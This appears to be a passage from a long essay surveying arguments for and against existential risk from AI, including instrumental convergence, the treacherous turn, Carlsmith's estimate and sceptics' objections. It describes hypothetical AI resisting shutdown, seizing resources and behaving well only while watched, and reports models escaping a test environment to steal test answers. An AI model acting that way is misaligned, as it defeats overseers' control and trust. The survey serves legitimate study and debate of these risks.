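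In the chapter, Yudkowsky also warned both sides against concluding that a powerful machine will do something merely because it could, which he called the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect that it will. People who promise a cure for cancer and people who forecast robot armies both need to explain why the machine would do either.

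Bostrom turned the point about motives into the thesis that a machine can apply its intelligence to any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The classic objection from moral philosophy is that if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. Bostrom replied that a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty reveals moral truths, or might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation to act on them. Many sceptics do not contest Bostrom's thesis. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument for alarm he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

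A more damaging objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not what is likely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, credits Chalmers with observing that intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice. Bostrom had already argued that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with human values. That was plausible when people expected programmers to write the goal by hand. It is less obvious for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, a good deal of it about right and wrong.

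But knowing what people value is different from valuing it. Carlsmith uses the example of a machine built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and learning what people mean by "good" would not make it try to win. He also doubts that intelligence makes people kind, given how many atrocities intelligent, strategic people have committed. So the orthogonality thesis stands as a claim about which machines are possible. Bostrom did not mean it to settle the factual question of how often training produces machines with bad goals.

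### Why different goals lead to the same means

Omohundro presented his argument in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008. Another speaker had just discussed the ethics of military robots, so Omohundro chose the most harmless machine he could think of, a robot that plays chess. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, and it would play less in future if someone changed its goal, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent both. More energy and computing power would let it play more chess, or better chess.

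He described these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and added that he did not care whether the system was built from neural networks or theorem provers, so deep learning did not make his argument obsolete. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, although some adults in his audiences had stood up and screamed at him.

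Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have a good reason to fill in their tax return without feeling any urge to do it. He listed five things that almost any goal would give a machine reason to pursue: staying in existence, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer paperclips. It would need metal, energy and factories. People would be a possible threat, because they might interfere, and also a source of material. The machine would do all this without hostility and without making a mistake by its own standards. Giving it a modest target may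 not help. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, if it is never quite certain and checking doesn't interfere with its goal.

Bostrom limited the claim more carefully than many people who retell the example, and the frightening version requires a machine without serious opposition. A machine with no easy way to expand might not find expansion worth the effort, and one with equally strong rivals might have nothing left to take.

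One objection is that the chess robot could never behave like this. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program searches only board positions, which don't include its power supply or its owner. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's choice of example invited the criticism. But his argument was about systems that can predict how their own actions affect the world. Carlsmith includes this ability in his definition of the dangerous kind of system, which plans using an accurate picture of what it could gain from power over people.

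The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a stronger objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom infers that most intelligent agents will pursue power from the claim that power would help with most goals, and Thorstad argues that this does not follow. Money would help Thorstad with nearly everything he wants, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for alarm also requires agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Several researchers have tried to supply the missing steps with mathematics, and most of them use a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues presented in 2021. Turner and colleagues prove that for most possible goals, in a certain sense of "most", an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose being switched off leads to one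 outcome and staying on leaves a choice of three. If we rank the four outcomes at random, staying on is best three times out of four. Thorstad denies that such results establish catastrophic power-seeking. The results also treat all goals alike, although nobody picks a machine's goals at random.

The obvious reply is that Thorstad's values keep him from robbing banks, and whether a machine would have such values is what's in dispute. Carlsmith's version of the argument also requires only some machines to seek power on a large scale, whereas Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of them would. Still, Thorstad's objection shows that instrumental convergence is alarming only when combined with evidence that training will leave machines without the scruples that restrain most people.

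### Russell and the badly stated objective

Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, stated that problem without relying on Good's intelligence explosion. He said the whole field had defined an intelligent machine as one that achieves the objective people give it. People cannot state their objectives completely, so a machine that is more intelligent by this definition may serve them worse. In 2014 he gave a technical reason. If the objective depends on only some of the things a machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extremes, because doing so doesn't count against the objective. The result may be terrible if somebody cares about one of those other things.

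His example in *Human Compatible*, which Thorstad quotes at length, is a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours so that it can test the compounds on everyone, because that is the quickest way to find the one that works.

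In a separate article, Thorstad counts Russell among the defenders of the intelligence explosion, but Russell's restatement does not depend on it. The machine can come from several decades of ordinary engineering, as long as it is good at reaching objectives and people are bad at stating them. Small versions of this problem already exist. In one that Thorstad describes, researchers wanted a simulated robot to put a red brick on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. The robot stood the red brick on end instead. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain what people want and look for evidence in how people behave. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch probably has information the machine lacks.

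Thorstad replies that Russell's cancer machine is too stupid to be a superintelligence. He gave GPT-4o, by then an old model from the AI company OpenAI, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everybody tumours. It refused at once and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models do not take instructions as literally as a genie in a story does, which makes the simplest form of Russell's worry much less convincing than it was in 2019.

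It does not address another form of the argument. What a system writes about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, and the goals it picks up in training may differ from the ones its designers rewarded. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys. When they put it where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that such examples involve very simple systems, and he expects wider training to reduce the problem. Yudkowsky would not be reassured, because in 2008 he had already described the difficulty as getting software to do what its owner means. Both sides can accept that an advanced model can correctly interpret what people mean, but they disagree about whether training reliably makes it act accordingly when the stakes are high and the circumstances are new.

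### How a machine might win

*Superintelligence* brought these ideas together and added an account of how control might pass to a machine. Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its ability, so he thought the change would probably be explosive when it came. He also compared the speed of brains and hardware. In Carlsmith's summary, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip runs about ten million times faster. The leading project could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to impose its will on the world.

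The book's most influential idea is probably the "treacherous turn". A machine with the wrong goal has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise correct it or turn it off. A safe machine and a dangerous one that is waiting would therefore both be expected to behave well during testing. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), this kind of trouble can arise only if the system knows whether it is in training or in use.

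Critics can fairly complain that a theory which discounts good behaviour is hard to refute. But researchers can check some of its consequences, for instance whether systems act differently when they appear to believe nobody is watching.

Much of the rest of the book is about remedies. Bostrom considered limiting what the machine can do, for instance by confining it, but like Vinge he expected such limits to fail eventually. The remaining option is to shape the machine's goals, but direct instructions are risky, because a machine told to make people happy might do it with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He therefore preferred to give the machine a procedure for working out what people would want if they had thought about it longer and better.

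Hanson had argued against the idea that one project could outrun everybody else six years before the book appeared, in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. MIRI collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools for making better tools will soon let it overtake the entire world economy. He thought investors would laugh, because useful improvements come from many firms, which buy from and copy one another. Yudkowsky thought firms offered no real precedent for a mind that rewrites itself. If Hanson is right, a single paperclip machine is unlikely to conquer the world, though many machines from many companies could still leave people without control.

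Greater intelligence may also fail to bring power. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, offers the counterexample that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, also choose how to build and train their successors. And societies learn from accidents. Carlsmith gives the examples of nuclear power, which the United States cut back after accidents, and human cloning, which people have mostly declined to attempt. He expects early AI failures to cause similar reactions, but says these might not be enough if progress is too quick, careful companies lose out to careless ones, or a system hides its aims until it can no longer be corrected.

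### Why a small probability might be enough

Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might have a billion years ahead of it.

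Bostrom put numbers on this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for the next billion years, and each lives for about a century, there are 10 million billion lives to come. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

Many philosophers reject the moral assumption. Thorstad points to Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, who deny that bringing additional people into existence makes the world better. On their view, people who are never born lose nothing. The reply is that extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. With eight billion people, a 5 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who rejects Parfit's view therefore still has plenty of reason to worry.

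The moral premise therefore makes a practical difference mainly when the probability of disaster is tiny. It has another weakness in those cases, because if a minute chance of losing 10 million billion lives outweighs everything else, it can justify nearly any sacrifice, and nobody can measure a chance that small. The leading advocates have mostly not relied on the premise in this form. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, part of an earlier exchange with critics, Bostrom based his case on a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart people within fifty years. Chalmers thought that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which is a modest request. So it matters a great deal whether the probability of disaster is one in ten or one in a million.

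### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith published the best-known attempt to work it out in April 2021, while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. He set a deadline of 2070 and split the argument into six conditions, giving each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones hold. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans.

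| Condition, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
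| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent, but it depends on the input probabilities, and Carlsmith called his "unstable". He gave a 40 per cent probability both to safe systems being difficult to build and to serious damage growing into total loss of control. Somebody who puts both at 80 per cent gets 21 per cent, while somebody who puts both at 10 per cent gets 0.3 per cent, a 64-fold difference even if they agree about everything else. Carlsmith's own pessimistic and optimistic inputs gave about 40 per cent and 1 per cent.

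The first two conditions are about technology and money. If progress since 2021 has made both practically certain, and the probabilities of the other four are unchanged, the overall estimate rises to just under 10 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent, but in the note announcing this he did not state which of the six probabilities had changed.

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can make the result too high or too low. People hesitate to call anything 95 per cent certain, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. They may also underrate the fifth condition because they fail to imagine a world in which the first four have come true. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He added that catastrophes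 could also happen without meeting all his conditions, which would raise the total. He also said that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which may have raised his estimates.

The calculation is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Thorstad's objections, for example, apply mainly to the estimates of 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems and 65 per cent for harmful power-seeking. Anyone who finds him persuasive can lower those two estimates and recalculate the overall probability.

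### The strong and weak forms in 2025

The strongest widely circulated version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, which replaces the older picture of programmers writing a mind by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody knows what aims the numbers contain. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. They expect training to produce goals just as far from its target. A mistake with a superintelligence would be fatal, leaving no second attempt, so they want an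 international agreement to stop the work.

This does not mean that superintelligence is close. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, had insisted that worrying about superintelligence is not the same as predicting that it will arrive soon. The claim in the title also applies only if somebody builds superintelligence.

The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is its near certainty. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan ahead, test a system, look inside it and retrain it. Carlsmith also finds the comparison with evolution sobering, yet he put the chance that safe systems would be difficult to build at 40 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of almost 100 per cent assumes that every safeguard will fail, including ones nobody has invented yet. They answer that engineers can only practise on systems too weak to be dangerous, and that those lessons may not carry over to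 the first dangerous one. This is a good reason for fear but a weaker one for near certainty, and it may fall short of the standard Yudkowsky himself set when he wrote about giant cheesecakes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for alarm without assuming a sudden jump in ability, a plot by machines or a single system that turns on its makers. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mostly because companies need their work. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, people lose most of the income that gives companies a reason to serve them.

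Governments would also have less reason to listen to their citizens if they lived on taxes from AI profits rather than from citizens' labour. Companies that keep people in charge would lose to those that don't. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich while nearly all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities. Making each system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because the owners would face the same competitive pressure.

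Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop this even if they noticed it, because the pressures reinforce one another. Voters might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit on influencing the state and public opinion.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this reply inadequate. He complains that such scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that makes them better, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History, he argues, is full of conflict over new technology, and people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. He thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

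He is right that people would resist, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe a mechanism, without giving a probability to compare with Carlsmith's. But the resistance would also have to succeed. When workers and citizens won such conflicts in the past, they could strike, refuse to fight or withhold taxes, and employers, armies and governments still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

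## Why do others dismiss the alarm, and where do their reasons come from?

Sceptics have seldom argued their case at the length Bostrom and Carlsmith gave the opposite one. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found plenty of scepticism in interviews, opinion columns and social media posts but hardly any in scholarly journals. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which is on the alarmed side, but some leading sceptics also say that nobody had spelled out their view. Yampolskiy (2021) nevertheless listed more than thirty objections in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

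Most reasons for dismissing the alarm are versions of five claims: that machines cannot really think, that promises about AI are always exaggerated, that the danger is too distant to study, that intelligence is not a single quantity and does not bring a wish to dominate, and that belief in the danger resembles a religion. Each claim has its own history, and people who hold different ones sometimes contradict each other.

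### Machines cannot really think

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because nobody foresees every consequence of the instructions they give. A better answer came from the checkers programs that Wiener described in 1960, which learned to beat the people who wrote them.

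Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, had a more specific objection. In a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that people cope with the world through bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation. Most of this never takes the form of rules, which were nearly all that the programs of the time contained. Dreyfus had also been scornful about computer chess, and AI researchers were delighted when he lost a game to an MIT program in 1967, though the loss did little to weaken his argument.

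Dreyfus was largely right about the weakness of programs built from rules. But researchers eventually switched to neural networks, which learn skills from examples, and nobody can write those skills out as rules either.

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous version of the claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. He matches the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and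 still understand no Chinese.

In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books and applied the same reasoning. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, and only behave as if they did because people design them that way. Since a machine without desires cannot decide to destroy anybody, he saw no real danger of computers rising up by themselves.

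Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room, but the debate over AI's dangers doesn't depend on settling that question. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument cannot show that machines will perform badly. Vinge conceded too much when he wrote that there might never be a singularity if Searle was right. As Chalmers saw, the alarm is about what machines do, and a chess program beats people without wanting to win. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Whether the models understood what they were doing made no difference to the company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the attack as the first publicly known one that AI agents designed and carried out themselves.

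Searle's argument does matter to what people would lose if machines took over. Moravec could welcome the robots as humanity's children because he thought they would have minds. If Searle is right, they would not, and nobody would be there to enjoy the world they inherited, which is a reason for more alarm rather than less.

### AI always promises too much

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, traces the overselling to the field's name. She calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that McCarthy coined in a grant application for a two-month summer project in 1956. Bold forecasts followed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can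 do.

The British government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, whether AI research was worth funding. In his 1973 report, he found that no part of the field had delivered the major results its researchers had promised. He blamed combinatorial explosion. A program that weighs ten options at each of five steps has 100,000 sequences to check. With twenty steps it has a hundred billion billion, so a method that solves a small problem can be useless on a realistic one. Britain then stopped paying for AI research at most of its universities, and the US military's research agency cut its support in the same decade, in what became known as the first AI winter.

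A second AI winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that held hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules from specialists, and found that they were expensive to maintain and failed in any case the rules did not cover.

Drew McDermott, who later objected to Chalmers's argument for a singularity, had criticised his own field in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), where he complained about "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove, and should instead call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anybody that it understands something.

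A run of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust the next person who names a date, but a poor reason to think the event will never happen. The alarmed have failed forecasts of their own, such as Good's guess that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. Simon and Newell were wrong about chess by nearly thirty years, but an IBM computer did beat the world champion in 1997. The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described also has a partial remedy, since a trained network can learn which few options are worth examining. Pessimists made mistakes too. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, the method that later worked.

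McDermott's complaint has held up better than Lighthill's verdict. It applies equally to a company that announces a model that "reasons" and to a safety researcher who reports that a model "schemes" or "wants" to survive. In both cases, the question is what the system did and whether a plainer word would describe it just as well.

### The danger is too distant to study

By 2015 deep learning had made it harder to say that AI never delivers, and sceptics began to argue instead that the danger was far off. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and was by then at Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compared the worriers to people who see more efficient combustion engines and conclude that warp drives are coming soon. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI research institute, polled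 his colleagues on the timing in 2016 and wrote that many researchers put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Brooks gave the fullest reasons in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He argued that when a person does one thing well, observers can usually infer a good deal about what else that person can do, but that they wrongly make the same inference about machines. He also thought that superintelligence could not take the world by surprise, because people would first have lived with many less capable machines and changed both the machines and the world.

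The science writer Robert Hart replied in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* that these critics had missed Bostrom's argument. Bostrom says in his preface that he does not claim a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict when it will come. According to Hart, the argument requires only that an intelligence explosion is logically possible and that we need to prepare for it. But many things are logically possible that nobody should prepare for. Yampolskiy argues more convincingly that nobody knows how long it takes to make a superintelligent machine safe, and that if this takes longer than building one, a distant deadline is a reason to start early. Russell made the same point by changing Ng's comparison. In his version, people are already planning to move the human race to Mars but have not considered what they will breathe there.

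Ng's argument, unlike Searle's, depends on the state of the technology, which has changed. Anyone who dismissed the danger in 2015 purely because they thought it was centuries away now needs another reason. In 2017 Hart could still report the critics' observation that AI was effective only at specific tasks, such as driving and winning the quiz show Jeopardy!. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told his audience that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself, and that they should take recursive self-improvement seriously. Narayanan rejects much of the argument for alarm, so he had no reason to exaggerate this.

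But Ng's argument had some merit when he made it. Much of the early safety work assumed that programmers would write AI minds by hand, which supported Legg's warning about starting without a concrete design. Some of that research was premature because advanced AI was still far off, even if the worry behind it was sound.

### Intelligence is not one quantity and brings no wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2015 that people who fear an AI takeover project the psychology of an alpha male onto the idea of intelligence. In his view, intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and wanting power is a separate trait that evolution gave to some animals. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, developed this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that natural selection gave us drives to survive and compete for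 status because our ancestors had to do both. Machines did not evolve this way, so they will not have these drives unless somebody builds them in.

This argument partly agrees with Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. It disagrees with him about instrumental convergence, which does not require an urge to dominate.

In a public Facebook exchange with LeCun and Zador in October 2019, Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. The dispute had moved from evolution and alpha males to safeguards. LeCun assumed that engineers can and will write adequate ones, while Russell's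 whole case is that people are bad at stating what they want.

A related objection is that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, and that animals and machines have different mixtures of them, which nobody can rank on a single scale. He also criticised "thinkism", the belief that thought alone solves problems. Curing cancer, for example, also requires experiments, and cells grow at the same speed however intelligent the researcher is. Bender similarly argues that "AI" covers programs that do different things, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, choosing chess moves, translating text and matching photographs of faces, so success at one is no evidence of progress in the others.

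Kelly is right that intelligence is not a single ladder, and the diagrams that place a mouse, a village idiot, Einstein and a superintelligence along one line prove nothing. But the argument for alarm does not depend on the ladder. Carlsmith's version requires only machines that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, and such machines could still be very bad at other tasks, such as tying shoelaces. Kelly's remark about experiments is a stronger objection, because it gives a reason to expect that delays in the physical world would slow an intelligence explosion, however fast the machines think.

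Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticized Bostrom for the opposite reason to Pinker's. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she described four fallacies, including one she took from McDermott's complaint about names and the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She sees no evidence in psychology or neuroscience that pure reasoning can be separated from the body, emotions and culture that shape a person's goals, so a superhumanly intelligent machine that values only paperclips may be impossible. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

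Pinker and Mitchell cannot both be right, because Pinker's argument depends on intelligence and goals being separate and Mitchell's depends on their being joined. Mitchell's position is more interesting because, if true, it would refute a premise that most other sceptics accept. But she infers it from human beings, the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has studied, and machines already do many things that once seemed to require a human life. Carlsmith's example of a machine that knows what winning at chess is and plays to lose is also a problem for her position.

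Another argument against the alarm comes from biology. Four AI researchers, one of them a vice-president at Google, argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that superior intelligence is not what drives other species extinct (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues). When plants spread and diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere and are thought to have helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species can destroy another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. The researchers wrote that AI does none of these on its own, and that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive because they supply its chips and electricity.

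The plants are a strange example because they did their damage without intelligence, malice or any wish to dominate. They are much closer to Yudkowsky's indifferent machine than to the conquering one that Richards and colleagues meant to rule out. Richards and colleagues' argument that a superintelligence would depend on humans is stronger, but it holds only while that dependence lasts. They concede that if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, a superintelligence might decide that humans were superfluous. They expect full automation to take a long time and to give people several "checkpoints" at which to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about gradual disempowerment, raised the question of whether people would intervene, since at each checkpoint somebody makes money by carrying on.

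### The belief resembles a religion

Comparisons with religion are nearly as old as the idea of the singularity, and Rees's remark about the Rapture was an early one. The logician Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, turned the comparison into an argument in *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic* (2012). Fideism is belief that rests on faith without rational support. They argued that a valid proof from plausible premises or good empirical evidence could justify belief in an event that is momentous, unseen and far off in time, such as a Christian miracle. They found neither for the singularity. They added that it might still happen, since a belief without good support can turn out to be true.

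In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, described the two sides as rival churches. He called the believers "Singularitarians" and those who hold that machines can never think "AItheists". He thought that ultraintelligence was logically possible but that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it, and he called worrying about it "irresponsibly distracting".

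Others trace the belief to science fiction or mythological language. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) write that the debates about AI "grow out of 1990s science fiction", and name Vinge. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, blames mythological language for both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian hopes. Farrell and Shalizi are right about Vinge's influence, but Turing, Wiener and Good had already made most of the argument in nonfiction by 1965.

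Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Kepler's astronomy grew partly out of mysticism about geometry, but he was right that the planets move in ellipses. Comparing the alarm to religious faith was also fairer in 2012 than it is now. Bringsjord and colleagues complained that believers had no empirical evidence, but researchers can now test whether AI systems deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, and can measure how much AI research is automated. A prophecy of the Rapture can't be tested in this way. Richards and colleagues, who compare the case for alarm to Pascal's wager on the existence of God, admit that extinction by AI is scientifically possible in a way that hell is not.

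Both sides resort to name-calling. Yampolskiy collected dozens of insults aimed at people who worry about AI, among them "crypto-religious" and "nerd Apocalypse", and then compared the most determined sceptics to climate change deniers. His comparison is no better than those insults, since the "scientific consensus" he accuses the sceptics of denying is that of the AI safety community, which people mostly join because they are already worried.

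Critics who compare the alarm to religion do identify some bad habits, such as treating a machine's good and bad behaviour alike as confirmation of the danger, or letting an infinite loss outweigh every objection about its probability. But they can point these out without calling anybody a cultist.

### AI as normal technology

None of these claims is an alternative account of where AI is going. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor offered one in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They suspected that many people already held some version of it but had never written it down because it seemed too obvious. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word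 does not mean mundane or predictable either.

They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which sets them apart from most earlier sceptics, but they doubt that society will change at the same speed. They separate four things that forecasters often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or a company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy. Invention can be very fast while the other three take decades.

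Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, factories gained little from electric motors. The gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also required them to hire, train and manage workers differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI's progress in chess and driving. DeepMind's AlphaZero took only a few hours to teach itself to play chess better than any human, because it could play against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round put cars on public roads among people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to resemble driving. For the same reason, they distrust test results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam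 mostly tests knowledge of law, which language models are good at retrieving, and hardly tests the judgement lawyers use every day.

The evidence on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. About 40 per cent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each. Both points are fair, but they make the figures inconclusive and don't show that AI is spreading slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects instead that even if the effects are gradual at first, this doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

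### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI. They admit that in chess the human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like that. They make the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

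On this view, people can stay in control without first solving alignment. Bostrom relied on giving a powerful machine the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt those goals can be perfected and want to limit the machine's power instead. They borrow most of their methods from engineering and computer security: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system that crosses a set limit, actions that people can reverse, and the rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task requires. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision, and think companies will mostly want it, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

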